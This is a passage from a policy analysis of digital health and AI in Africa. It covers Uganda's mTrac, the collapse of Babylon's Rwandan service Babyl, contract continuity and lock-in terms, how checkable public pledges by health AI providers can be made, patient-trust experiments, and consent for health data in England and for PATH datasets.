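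McCann (2012), then a technology specialist at UNICEF Uganda, described the problem in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing*. One project might track drug shortages in Moroto on 50 Samsung phones while another did the same in Gulu on BlackBerries, and the two probably couldn't share data. At a meeting with the ministry about overlapping applications, one aid organisation was asked about linking them and replied that its own had a database, "so in theory, yes". One reader who was unhappy with the halt described another East African country, where the central ministry had made a remote district give up a regional system that worked well for an unfinished national one that the staff didn't trust.

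The ministry did let a few projects expand, including mTrac, which health workers use to text weekly reports of diseases and malaria drug stocks from their own phones. Its designers started from forms the ministry already used and connected it to DHIS2, the free, open-source software in which Uganda keeps its national health data. By March 2013, mTrac had reached every government health facility in all 112 districts. Setting it up cost about $4.5 million, most of it from international donors. The ministry then took over some of the running costs, but not the cost of the text messages.

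Huang and colleagues report that shortages of the main malaria drugs fell from 25% to 14% in the 18 months after mTrac arrived. They give no comparison group, and one of them worked for UNICEF, which developed the underlying software. Village volunteers also reported shortages through their own version of mTrac, but the national supply chain couldn't respond, and that version stopped for a time.

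*Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* compares mTrac with two other tools that reached national scale, MomConnect in South Africa and RapidSMS in Rwanda. All three had government ownership, worked on basic phones and fitted existing reporting systems. Some projects that never got past the pilot stage may have had these features too, so the features are better seen as necessary for reaching national scale than as sufficient.

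The halt did not end pilotitis. Uganda did not launch its national eHealth policy and strategy until May 2018, according to MEASURE Evaluation's *Building a Strong and Interoperable Digital Health Information System for Uganda*. By 2023 the country had hosted more than 50 digital health pilots in a decade, many of them now considered redundant, and the government was again calling for an end to pilots. In *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023), ICTworks doubts that the second attempt will do better than the first.

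Money may be part of the reason. A ministry can set excellent technical standards and still depend on donors to run every tool that meets them. In January 2015 Uganda's health ministry held a workshop on its new policy and asked each participant to write down their top priority. *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* (Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues, 2015) reports that 15 of the 132 cards listed systems that could exchange data, and two concerned financial management.

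At the 2026 World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, the charities Living Goods and CARE brought together governments, donors, companies and implementers to discuss AI for community health. Participants wanted ministries to set technical standards, govern data and accountability, coordinate the many funders, and build AI into national systems instead of running it as separate projects. The charities' briefing warns that donors often pay for pilots, but lasting services also need money for integration, maintenance, training, user support and oversight, according to Nkosi (2026), in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*. It adds that in many places better supervision or a reliable supply of medicines will do more good than AI.

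This advice is close to what Uganda asked for fourteen years earlier, except for the emphasis on funding. Living Goods stands to gain from such funding because it works with African governments on AI for community health workers, but the history of mTrac supports the advice.

### Babyl in Rwanda

Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health, started in 2016 and was, on paper, the opposite of a short pilot. Babylon's founder argued that AI could make primary care cheaper and easier to reach. Patients dialled a short code on any mobile phone, a nurse or doctor called them back, and prescriptions and laboratory orders arrived by text message. AI was a smaller part of the service than Babylon's reputation suggests. According to Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019), nurses in Rwanda did the initial sorting of patients that software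 did in Britain. INSEAD describes Babyl adding AI to that step later. The case is therefore mainly about a health system's dependence on a foreign AI company, rather than about AI itself.

In March 2020 the Rwandan government signed a ten-year partnership with Babyl. Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) announced that members of the public insurance schemes would have access and Babyl's platform would eventually hold the medical records of a large share of the population. According to Postelnicu's *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government*, the community insurance scheme was to pay for every appointment. Rwanda therefore had the payment mechanism that all seven countries in the 2023 comparison lacked.

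Babyl's care was good, at least for common illnesses. In *The Medium Matters* (Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues, 2025), local people trained to act out malaria or a respiratory infection made 1,461 visits to health facilities and 1,071 calls to Babyl. Babyl's staff handled malaria as well as the facilities did and were almost 30 percentage points more likely to handle the respiratory infection correctly. Callers waited over an hour less and paid about 20% less for malaria and 40% less for the infection. The Gates Foundation funded both the study and Babyl, but the comparison is hard to fault because staff at the facilities and the call centre dealt with the same patients acting out the same symptoms.

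People who used the service, or chose not to, had more mixed opinions. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) is based on 20 focus groups with 160 people and interviews with 32 health workers, managers and Babyl agents, held between October 2022 and January 2023. Participants included people who had stopped using Babyl, people who had registered but never called, and people who had never registered. Users liked saving time and travel, and rural people saved about $2 to $3 on each visit they avoided. Women in particular valued being able to ask about private matters without anyone else knowing.

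The main obstacles were practical. Registration took several steps, and everyone over 50 in the groups needed help from a Babyl agent, but five of the twelve health centres had no agent. The service did not cover children or long-term illnesses such as diabetes, so some people used it once for a cough and then went back to the clinic. Only 12 participants were over 50, and the article gives two different counts of rural participants (92 and 124), so its percentages are best treated as rough.

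Clinic staff complained instead that they could not see Babyl's consultation records. "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred", one said. Patients arrived to collect medicines that had run out, and managers didn't know who was accountable when something went wrong. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* describes Babyl as successfully integrated into the health system. Agreements and insurance payments would give that impression, but the staff who dealt with its patients felt that it ran alongside their clinics rather than as part of them. Patients picked up on these doubts and tended to avoid a service that their own clinic didn't endorse.

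### One month's warning

Babylon had an operating loss of $369.8 million in 2022, according to allAfrica. The New York Stock Exchange delisted the company at the end of June 2023. On 7 August, as a rescue merger collapsed, Babylon emailed employees that it would begin winding down Babyl Rwanda while looking for a new owner, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*. Two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy that week.

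Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl on the day of the email to work out a contingency plan, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Two weeks later, Babyl was still telling the newspaper that its operations were uninterrupted. A former employee told allAfrica that the service stopped around 7 September. The ministry advised sick people to go to the nearest health facility.

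British patients fared better. Healthcare Dive (2023) reports that the American firm eMed bought almost all of Babylon's UK business at the end of August, and that the administrators who arranged the sale said it would cause "the least possible disruption".

It is unclear how many Rwandans lost the service. The government's announcement gave 2 million registered users in March 2020, Telecare Aware gives 2.8 million for the end of 2022, and The EastAfrican gave both 2.4 and 2.5 million in August 2023. Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, written by the team that ran Babyl, reports 4.5 million consultations, while The EastAfrican reported 3.5 million. Growth explains some of these differences, but not why The EastAfrican's user figures are lower than Telecare Aware's earlier one.

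All the user counts are registrations, and only about half of the first 2 million people to register had ever used the service to seek care. University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) therefore probably overstates the harm when it refers to 2.8 million people whose healthcare was disrupted overnight. The number of patients treated each day is a better guide to the harm. Babyl handled up to about 4,000 patients a day. Spread evenly over the 450 health centres it worked with, they would add about nine patients a day at each.

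### Insolvency or redesign

The press and most commentators say Babyl closed because its parent ran out of money. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* says Babyl halted "for system redesign", and elsewhere attributes the closure to poor integration, dependence on donors and other implementation problems.

The timing suggests that insolvency was the immediate cause of the closure. Babylon announced the wind-down on the day its rescue failed, and Babyl's managers were looking for investors, which they probably wouldn't have done if the state had only wanted a pause to improve the system. The interviews in the 2026 study ended about eight months before the closure, so they can't show what caused it. Some of the study's authors also work for the Rwanda Social Security Board, the state insurer and Babyl's partner, which might prefer an account in which the government was in charge.

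The redesign account still helps explain why Rwanda put its effort into e-Ubuzima instead of reviving Babyl. The ministry wanted e-Ubuzima, a locally built record system, in all public health facilities by the end of 2025, according to TechCabal's *Rwanda hopes to ditch paper health records by December with e-Ubuzima rollout*. The problems that clinic staff described may also have made Babyl harder to rescue, since anyone taking it over would first have had to connect it to the clinics.

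Babyl's finances may also have put buyers off. In *Babyl Paradox*, Vota (2025) blames foreign ownership, because decisions made in London ended a service in Rwanda. Mark Mugarura, a reader who seems to have worked at Babyl, replied that the parent had taken on too much debt too early, and that telemedicine earns very little per consultation unless it also attracts middle-income customers. If Mugarura is right, local ownership alone would not have saved the service. The 2020 announcement gave neither the price the insurer would pay for a consultation nor the cost of providing one, and without those figures outsiders can't tell whether Babyl could have survived on its own.

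### What a continuity plan has to contain

A continuity plan is a written arrangement for keeping a service running, or closing it safely, if the provider or funder leaves. Rwanda's minister had to work one out on the day the wind-down began, which suggests that any continuity plan in the ten-year agreement was inadequate.

The plan needs a reserve held by a third party, where the provider's creditors can't reach it. Insurance payments cover a service while it is running, but they don't help if the parent company collapses and takes the local bank balance with it. Suppose that a consultation costs $3 (an invented figure) and that the reserve has to last six months. At 4,000 consultations a day, six days a week, that is 624,000 consultations, or about $1.9 million. The Gates Foundation gave Babyl $2.2 million. A funder could put part of such a grant into a reserve instead of spending it all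 on growth. In Rwanda, a reserve would have paid for time to find another operator.

A bankrupt company can't honour a promise of six months' notice. A ministry gets more protection from early warnings, such as a duty to report when the parent company has less cash than a year's losses, breaks the terms of a loan or is delisted by a stock exchange. Babylon had $77.7 million in cash in the first quarter of 2023. At the previous year's rate of operating losses, that would last about eleven weeks, though operating losses are only a rough guide to how fast a company spends cash. A cash warning would have reached Rwanda's ministry in the spring. Even a delisting clause would have given it about ten weeks' notice before the service stopped, instead of one month.

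The ministry also needs the right to run the software and a current copy of the records. The provider can deposit its code and a licence to use it with a third party, which releases both to the ministry if the provider fails. For an AI tool, the deposit has to include the trained model. If the provider rents its model from another company, it should test a second model on the same cases in advance, because a replacement may make different mistakes. The provider should send records to the national system after every consultation, and the contract should state that a liquidator cannot sell them. Sharing records this way would have helped Rwanda long before the bankruptcy, because clinic staff would have known what Babyl's doctors had prescribed.

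A lasting service needs trained local staff, but they are not enough. Babyl employed more than 600 people in Rwanda, including doctors, nurses, call centre agents and software developers, and had its own managing director there. They knew how to run the service, but they lost their jobs because the parent company controlled whether it continued. A contract could let the ministry or the insurer hire the whole team on existing terms if the provider fails.

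Somebody has to be ready to take over if the operator leaves, so the contract can name a successor, perhaps the state insurer, a university hospital or a rival company, and give it the right to run the service temporarily while the ministry finds a permanent operator. Babyl began looking for a new owner on the day it announced the wind-down. A named successor and a reserve would probably have helped Rwanda more than anything else in the plan, but only if the service could cover its costs afterwards. If it couldn't, the successor would have needed a higher price from the insurer, or would have had to close the service too, but more slowly.

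The last part is a shutdown procedure that the provider has rehearsed. Babyl's patients received prescriptions as codes on their phones, and when such a system shuts down, a pharmacist may have no way to check a code. The provider could rehearse by switching the service off in one district for a day, which costs little. Staff would find out whether pharmacies could fill prescriptions from a printed list, whether clinics could find laboratory results, and what callers heard when they dialled the usual number. A rehearsal would not have saved Babyl, but it would have protected patients who were in the middle of treatment in September 2023.

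The same plan for the tuberculosis van might fit on two pages. The hardest part would be agreeing who will read the X-rays already taken if the software stops working.

### When the contract lasts too long

A long agreement carries the opposite risk, which is lock-in. If a ministry can't change supplier without losing its records, retraining its staff or rebuilding the service, the supplier can raise its prices or let quality slip. Rwanda's partnership with Babylon would have run until 2030, with the records of much of the population building up on the company's platform. If Babylon had prospered, the ministry might by now have had the weaker bargaining position.

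Something similar had happened in Uganda on a smaller scale. McCann describes how the education ministry hired an American company to write proprietary software for tracking attendance. The company never finished it, and people who asked how other systems could connect to it waited a year for one sentence of documentation. Understandably, some participants in the 2015 workshop called for open-source systems, and one wanted all health information to remain the property of Ugandans, in the ministry's care.

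If the software is open source, a ministry can hire someone else to maintain it, provided the ministry can find and pay people with the skills. If the provider won't publish its code, the contract can require it to document how other systems connect to the software, allow rival services to operate, and limit price rises. The ministry should also test whether it could leave the provider, for example by giving a different technical team a month of exported records once a year and asking them to load the records into another system.

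Meeting these terms takes time. After the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, China built a stand-alone system for reporting infectious diseases because negotiating with hospitals that all used different software would have taken too long. By the end of 2010, 68,000 facilities were using it. Huang and colleagues report that doctors had to enter the same details twice, in the national system and in their hospital's own. In an emergency, a ministry may sensibly accept a tool that doesn't connect to other systems, as long as the contract sets a date by which it must.

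Providers fairly object to short contracts, because a company that spends three years training agents and connecting clinics needs time to earn the money back. If the ministry can cancel at any moment, the company will invest as little as possible. One compromise is a ten-year agreement with reviews after the third and sixth years. At each review, the ministry could leave if the service had missed published targets for quality or access. It could also leave for other reasons if it repaid the documented investment that the provider had not yet recovered.

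## Making public commitments that can be checked

Patients rarely see the contract between a provider and a ministry, so it can do little to build their trust. A public commitment is a published promise specific enough for outsiders to check whether the provider kept it. Many promises about health AI are too vague to check, including some backed by large sums of money.

### Why a promise can be a reason for trust

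Anyone can promise to behave well, so a promise alone is weak evidence that they will. It is stronger evidence if breaking it would hurt the provider. Suppose, using invented figures, that the provider of the tuberculosis van has promised to run it for five years and will lose $200,000 in the fifth. Leaving early would cost the provider $1 million in future contracts, but only if other ministries heard about it. If the chance of that is 10%, leaving costs $100,000 on average, so a provider that thinks only of money will leave. If the promise names a closing date and a university reports each year on whether the van is still running, the chance might rise to 90%. Leaving would then cost $900,000 on average, and the provider would stay.

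A promise has to be specific, because nobody can show that a provider broke a vague one. It has to be visible to people whose opinion matters to the provider, and breaking it has to have consequences for the provider. Someone else has to judge whether the provider kept it, because a provider judging itself will usually decide that it did.

A company that plans to leave the region anyway would have to put something besides its reputation at stake, such as a deposit that goes to the district if the van service ends early. A deposit also helps a ministry judge which providers are likely to stay. Suppose that 50 of 100 providers would stay for five years and 50 wouldn't. All 100 can promise to stay, so a promise alone leaves the odds at 50%. If 40 of the providers that would stay and only 10 of those that wouldn't are willing to risk a $500,000 deposit, 80% of those that sign will stay. The drawback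 is that the ten reliable providers that refuse may be too small to afford the deposit.

Five questions test whether a promise has these properties:

1. Who is promising?
2. What exactly will they do?
3. By when?
4. How will anyone measure it, and who does the measuring?
5. What happens if they fail?

### Horizon 1000

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a project to bring AI tools to primary care in Africa, beginning in Rwanda. In OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), they commit $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support", with the "ambitious goal" of reaching 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028.

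The announcement makes clear who is promising, but not how much each partner will contribute. If one pulled out, outsiders could not work out what the other still owed. The partners commit to the money but only aim to reach the clinics, and "reaching" a clinic could mean anything from one nurse logging in once to staff using a tool with every patient. Fortune (2026) described the aim more firmly, as equipping 1,000 clinics with AI tools. The deadline is ambiguous by a year, since "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. OpenAI promises to learn openly and to judge success by what "meaningfully improves care", but does not specify how that will be measured or who will judge it. The announcement does not mention what happens if the project falls short.

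The $50 million averages $50,000 per clinic, or about $17,000 a year if it lasts three years. This is only a rough guide to what a clinic will get. Part of the $50 million is technology and staff time, and the partners haven't published how they value these. If half of it were access to OpenAI's models, the cash would average $25,000 per clinic. Some of that would go on shared work such as translation, testing and connecting the tools to national records, and some on the surrounding communities. A remote clinic without reliable power would need far more than one in Kigali.

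Little has been published about Horizon 1000's progress. When Bill Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, the Rwandan newspaper The New Times listed the projects he funds there. The list, republished by allAfrica as *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), still described Horizon 1000 as a plan and did not state how many clinics were using the tools. No count seems to have been published since. In September, the Gates Foundation announced a much larger commitment, of at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026).

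It is too early to call Horizon 1000 late, but without interim targets, outsiders can't tell whether it is on schedule or stuck. The partners could fix this cheaply by publishing, every six months, the number of clinics where staff had used a tool in the past month.

Loose goals can be useful. If failure brings a penalty, a careful organisation will promise 300 clinics instead of 1,000, even though the larger number may attract more effort and money. The partners could guarantee 300 and say that they hope for 1,000. The wording of a pledge also matters. "At least $1 billion" sets a minimum, whereas the foundation's pledge of "up to" $7.5 million over three years for an AI hub in Rwanda could technically be met by any payment, however small.

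### A code that binds nobody in particular

Some providers promise to follow a code of conduct that another organization has written. A prominent one is *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025), from the National Academy of Medicine, an American advisory body. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken any of the code's six commitments, which are to advance humanity, ensure equity, engage the people AI affects, improve the well-being of the workforce, monitor performance, and innovate and learn.

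The Academy is more specific about the actions it considers most urgent, and lists who should take part in each. Some lists are so broad that they include nearly everyone. The one for developing governance standards, for instance, includes developers, health systems, insurers, researchers, ethicists, professional associations, governments, patients, families and communities. The list for monitoring performance is too narrow, because the Academy assigns safety and quality measures to federal agencies, researchers, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations but not to developers. The summary of these actions includes no deadlines or penalties.

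That is acceptable in a guide, and Korsen (2025), announcing the code for the Academy, called it a "touchstone" for organisations working out their own approach. But a provider that advertises that it follows the code has promised almost nothing, so a ministry should ask the five questions about what the provider itself will do.

The code calls for independent evaluation, certification and public reporting of who holds a certificate, which would largely answer the fourth question. No certificate for the code seems to exist yet. In July 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which works on medical devices, announced that it was aligning itself with the code and intended to draw on it in its own work. The announcement describes the code as non-binding (AAMI, 2025).

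In a separate scheme that has got further, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, now offers a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. The law firm Baker Donelson points out that the certificate covers how an organisation governs AI, not individual products, so a certified hospital could still be using a poor tool.

### Free eye screenings

Google's pledge on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, is easier to check. In October 2024 the company licensed software that detects the disease to three firms, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra. According to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, the firms "will aim to deliver" 6 million free AI-supported screenings over ten years to poorly served communities in India and Thailand. Thailand's share is about 1 million.

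This pledge specifies a number, a price and a period. Its weakness is that Google announced what three other companies would aim to do. In *Artificial Intelligence Could Boost Eye Care in Low-Income Countries*, Worth (2025) reported a stronger version, in which the free screenings are a condition of the licence. If that is right, Google can hold the firms to it, but a patient charged for a screening probably can't. Unless Google publishes the licence, outsiders also can't find out what happens if the firms fall behind.

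When Google announced the pledge, its model had already supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the total had passed one million by March 2026. That is an increase of roughly 400,000 in 17 months, compared with the 850,000 needed at the average pace for 6 million in ten years. Even this comparison may overstate progress, because the total includes screenings by partners in Australia and doesn't separate free screenings from paid ones. A slow start is normal, since the firms first needed approval from local regulators. But Google doesn't seem to have published the number of free screenings in India and Thailand, which would show whether the firms are keeping the promise.

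A company can also keep a promise based on the wrong measure. The drug company AstraZeneca committed to using software from the Indian company Qure.ai to read 5 million chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. It announced in *A new era for Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) that it had reached this target, across more than 20 countries. The target covered only the number of X-rays read, so AstraZeneca could have met it even if nobody with a suspicious result ever saw a doctor. The software found high-risk nodules in nearly 50,000 people, about 1% of the total if each person had one X-ray. The announcement does not give how many of them had a follow-up scan or turned out to have cancer.

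### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose the provider of the tuberculosis van publishes this: "We are committed to safe, accurate AI and to supporting our partners for the long term." A version people could check might read as follows (the figures are invented).

> Before we start, the district hospital will test our software on local adults who have had a cough for two weeks or more, until it has included 100 people with tuberculosis. Everyone in the test will give sputum. If the software misses more than 15 of the 100, or flags more than 20% of the people without tuberculosis, we will not use it. We will publish the results within a month, whatever they are. Every three months we will publish how many people we screened, flagged and are known to have missed. We will report any fault that could have changed a patient's result to the district health officer within three days. If we clear someone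 and a laboratory finds within three months that they have tuberculosis, we will pay them $200. We will run the van until 31 December 2031. A bank holds $300,000 of our money and will pay it to the district if a university chosen by the ministry decides that we have stopped sooner or broken any other promise here.

Everyone in the test has to give sputum, including people the software clears. If the laboratory tested only those it flagged, nobody would find the cases it missed, and even a very poor tool would appear to catch everything. The test takes place at the hospital to save money. If 1 in 100 villagers has tuberculosis, finding 100 cases means testing about 10,000 people. Among hospital patients with a long cough, the share might be 1 in 10, so finding 100 cases would take about 1,000 tests. But these patients are sicker than most villagers, and the software may find their disease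 more easily, which is one reason for the quarterly figures.

The limit of 15 missed cases out of 100 allows for chance. Software that catches 90% of cases in the long run would miss more than 10 in about 42% of such tests, so a limit of 10 would often reject a good tool. With a limit of 15, that software would pass 96% of the time, while software that catches only 80% of cases would pass about 13% of the time.

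Compensation would cost the provider little. If the software screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, and misses 10 of those 100, the provider pays at most $2,000. But the payments also give the provider a reason to flag more people, since it pays nothing for a false alarm. The provider should therefore have to stay under the 20% limit on false alarms after the launch as well. Checking this requires the quarterly figures to include laboratory results for the people the software flagged.

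The promise gives errors as numbers of people, and the accompanying leaflet should explain what each kind of error means for a patient. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* showed patients draft labels for medical AI tools. Some found the accuracy figures reassuring, but others wanted to know the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

### Whether certificates and audits change trust

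A promise that people can check gives them a better reason for trust, but it may not lead them to trust more. The closest evidence comes from two American experiments on approval, certification and safety audits.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash. A booth would photograph the rash and an AI model would make an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated their trust in both diagnoses. The researchers randomly varied the details, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present and who had approved the software, so that they could estimate how much each detail changed people's choices. Trust ratings followed much the same pattern as the choices.

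In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each patient compared 16 pairs of labels and picked the device they would trust more.

| Information about the AI | Bracic and colleagues: change in choosing the visit (percentage points) | Zhu and colleagues: change in trusting the device (percentage points) |
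|---|---|---|
| Better performance | +32.5 (above a specialist, against below a general practitioner) | +16.6 (high against low) |
| Clinician present or checking results | +18.4 | +15.5 |
| Approval by a regulator | +11.1 | +19.3 |
| Certificate or endorsement | +11.1 (Mayo Clinic), +7.8 (local hospital) | +7.3 (medical experts) |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety audits | Not tested | +0.1 (not significant) |

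A certificate from the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital, was worth as much as approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the national regulator. A local hospital's certificate was worth less, even though a local test is the best evidence of how a tool performs on local patients. A provider might overcome this by having a well-known national university or the ministry endorse the local results. Both experiments took place in the United States, so it is unknown whether this would work in an African district.

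Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of managing safety. None of their labels described a device with no safety management, and they didn't compare an independent auditor with the company's own staff. Their audit result suggests that patients don't care much about the timing of audits, but it leaves open whether they care about having an outside auditor. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about labels for AI in general, many interviewees liked the idea of a central, independent body issuing the labels.

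Bracic and colleagues also found that people were no less likely to choose an AI trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men than one whose training data they knew nothing about. Encouragingly, disclosing this flaw put people off no more than saying nothing about the data did, perhaps because they already assumed the worst.

These answers are about imaginary devices, and most of the patients in the smartwatch experiment had a university degree. Regulatory approval raised trust by 25 points among people who read health information easily and by 14 among those who found it harder, so a written certificate may raise trust less in places where fewer people read well. Approval can also raise trust in a bad tool, so a certificate improves calibration only if the issuing body rejects bad tools. Bracic and colleagues varied approval and performance separately, so the 11-point figure is an average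 over good and bad software.

Neither experiment tested a provider's promise about its own future conduct, such as staying for five years or compensating patients. The case for such promises therefore depends on the reasoning about incentives and on the fact that a ministry can use a checkable promise even if patients never read it.

### Pledges and law

Critics object that companies use pledges to avoid regulation. A company chooses what to promise, can withdraw the pledge when money is short, and can cite it when a legislature proposes something stricter. A pledge also doesn't bind competitors who never make one, and patients may most need protection from those companies.

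The main argument for voluntary standards is that law is often slow to arrive, and a voluntary standard can fill the gap and later gain some legal force without a new law. Healthcare Dive describes private groups in the United States racing to set standards for medical AI while federal rules lag. The law firm Baker Donelson suggests that hospitals with the Joint Commission's certificate could use it as evidence in lawsuits or dealings with regulators, and that hospitals without a comparable system may face closer scrutiny as the standards spread. This is a forecast, though, and courts may see it differently.

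A ministry can copy a provider's public promise into the contract or licence, so that breaking it has legal consequences, without waiting for the courts. This is also a good way to find out whether the pledge is a substitute for law. A provider that means what it has published has little reason to refuse, so one that does refuse has probably allowed for the chance that it will break the promise.

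The law should set minimum accuracy, require providers to report dangerous faults and assign responsibility for injuries wherever the state can enforce it, because patients need these protections from every provider, not only from those that volunteer them. Pledges are more useful for things that laws seldom require, such as free screenings or a commitment to stay until a set date. They also help where the regulator has too few staff to apply an existing law, provided that the deposit backing the pledge is large enough and someone outside the company decides who gets it.

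## Collecting and using health data in ways people accept

The tuberculosis van collects data from everyone who visits. An X-ray taken to check someone for illness can later be used to train new software, sent to a server abroad or used to earn money for the provider. Someone who is happy to be screened may object to any of these uses.

Before interviewing 50 experts, Asiedu and colleagues asked them for the best and worst practices in collecting data. The table sorts the 18 published practices by the step each one affects. The researchers do not report how many experts named each practice.

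| Step | Good practice | Bad practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to collect | Work with local researchers and organisations; explain the purpose to communities and consult them; allow for cultural differences; sample widely across and within countries | Involve local researchers only as tokens; rely on biased data from hospitals or the internet; rely too much on community health workers |
| Consent | Get informed consent and ethical approval, and follow national rules | Take data without proper consent; leave people uninformed about how the data will be used; coerce them |
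| Recording and labelling | Develop better tools for collecting data | Underpay, exploit or manipulate the people who label data; leave out specialists with local knowledge |
| Storage | Keep data secure and confidential | None listed |
| Returning benefits | Make sure local participants benefit; compensate people fairly for the use of data | Make the finished model unavailable where the data came from |

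The experts said little about storing health data and almost nothing about reusing it, probably because they were asked about collecting it. Yet storage and reuse caused the largest public disputes about health data in England and Kenya.

### Deciding what to collect

A provider may not need new data. One doctor in Ghana told Asiedu and colleagues that it makes no sense to collect more while existing data sit unused. A public health researcher in Nigeria thought Africa was short of clean, structured data but doubted that it was short of health data overall. The hospital in the van's district, for example, may have years of chest X-rays and a paper register of laboratory results. Clerks could match the two in a few weeks. But those patients agreed to an X-ray for their own care, so the provider would still need approval from the ministry and an ethics committee.

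Hospital data also leave out people who never reach a hospital, which is one reason to collect some new data in villages even though it costs more. Cultural differences affect who appears in the new data. If an X-ray van has only male operators, some women may stay away, and the software will then be trained mostly on X-rays of men.

Relying on community health workers to collect all the data can cause problems, even though they are often the people a village trusts most. They already have other work, they may visit the same households repeatedly, and neighbours may hide a stigmatised illness from someone they meet every day. A provider can ask them to introduce the project and send other staff to collect part of the data.

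### Consent that people can refuse

A signature is poor evidence of consent if the person had no real choice. Someone with a bad cough who has walked two hours to a mobile X-ray van is likely to sign whatever form is required to be screened. The provider should therefore ask for separate consent to screening, to using the X-ray to train software and to sharing it with other organisations, and it should still screen people who agree only to the first.

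People also need to know who will keep the X-ray, whether a company can profit from it and how long they have to change their minds. The time limit matters because it is difficult to remove what a model has already learned from an X-ray, even though the provider can easily delete the file. The provider could publish the date on which training begins and promise to honour any withdrawal before then. To check whether people understand the explanation, someone who does not work for the provider could ask 20 people leaving the van what they had agreed to.

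Asking each person for consent is often impractical when a health service already holds the records of millions, so governments tend to include everyone who doesn't object. England has tried this twice with the records of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who keep long medical histories of most of the population.

The first attempt was care.data, a plan to copy information from GP records into a national database, link it to hospital records and make it available for research and planning. In January 2014 the National Health Service (NHS) sent households across England a leaflet that did not mention care.data by name or include an opt-out form. In a BBC poll the next month, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers reported that a society of actuaries had obtained years of hospital records for work on insurance. NHS England postponed the programme within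 weeks and abandoned it in July 2016.

Patients could tell their GP that they did not want the national data centre to pass on information that identified them, except for their own care. The centre failed to act on about 700,000 of these objections until April 2016, when it reached an agreement with the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. By then, about 1.2 million people, roughly 2% of patients, had objected, according to official figures.

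In May 2021 NHS Digital, the renamed data centre, announced that it would start collecting GP records on 1 July. People had about six weeks to object, and could do so in two ways. A form sent to the GP stopped the record from leaving the practice. A much easier online opt-out limited how national bodies could use confidential data but did not stop the collection, so some people probably chose the wrong one. NHS Digital recorded more than 1.2 million new online opt-outs in June, compared with roughly 100,000 in May. The total reached about 3 million, or one patient in 20. Ministers postponed the start to September and then indefinitely, and promised a public information campaign, a secure system for researchers and a way to delete the data of people who opted out later.

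These figures record what people did, so they are better evidence than a survey about imaginary data, but they are an imperfect measure of mistrust. Campaigners and newspapers urged people to opt out, and the deadline pushed some to decide in June who might otherwise have objected later or not at all. The 95% who did nothing include people who had never heard of the plan. Even so, the rush to opt out followed a short deadline and a confusing choice, both of which the government could have avoided. The opt-outs also hurt research because they leave the data less representative, and a model trained on the remaining records may be less accurate for groups that opt out more often.

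### How PATH built three datasets

*Designing Trust*, published by the non-profit global health organisation PATH, describes a detailed procedure for collecting medical data with local health workers. PATH worked with the University of Birmingham and local partners to build datasets for testing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models were meant for clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians during care but leaves the decisions to them.

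| | Kenya | Nigeria | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the questions | 145 nurses | 283 community health extension workers | 101 community health workers |
| Who answered them | 51 clinicians | 66 doctors | 20 clinicians |
| How they were collected | Two-day workshops | Website, over three months | Phone app, over three weeks |
| Result | 5,338 scenarios | Over 9,000 questions with answers, in five languages | 5,600 questions with answers, in two languages |

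The Kenyan team wanted 5,000 questions and expected 40 from each nurse, so it planned for 125 nurses. Some nurses produced fewer than 40, some missed the workshops, and some questions were too poor to use. PATH therefore advises teams to invite more people than they calculate they need.

Recruitment went through the health authorities. In Rwanda, a state agency identified the districts and the community health workers. The workers needed experience and a smartphone, and the agency had already handed out phones in those districts. This was practical, but it excluded health workers in less well-equipped districts, whose patients may have different problems.

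Before collecting anything, PATH has contributors sign a consent form and a separate intellectual property form, which settles who owns the dataset and who may sell or license it. PATH then trains the contributors. The Kenyan nurses learned to describe each case in four parts: situation, background, assessment and request. For example, a nurse might report that a two-year-old boy has had a fever and fast breathing for two days, that he has missed several vaccinations, that she suspects pneumonia, and that she wants to know whether to treat him or refer him to a hospital. The nurses drew most of their questions from memory, which PATH acknowledges can distort them.

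Language also affected the design. The Rwandan workers recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda, software transcribed them, and local nurses then checked their quality. Nigerian workers could type or speak, and attach photographs of a rash or recordings of a patient's symptoms.

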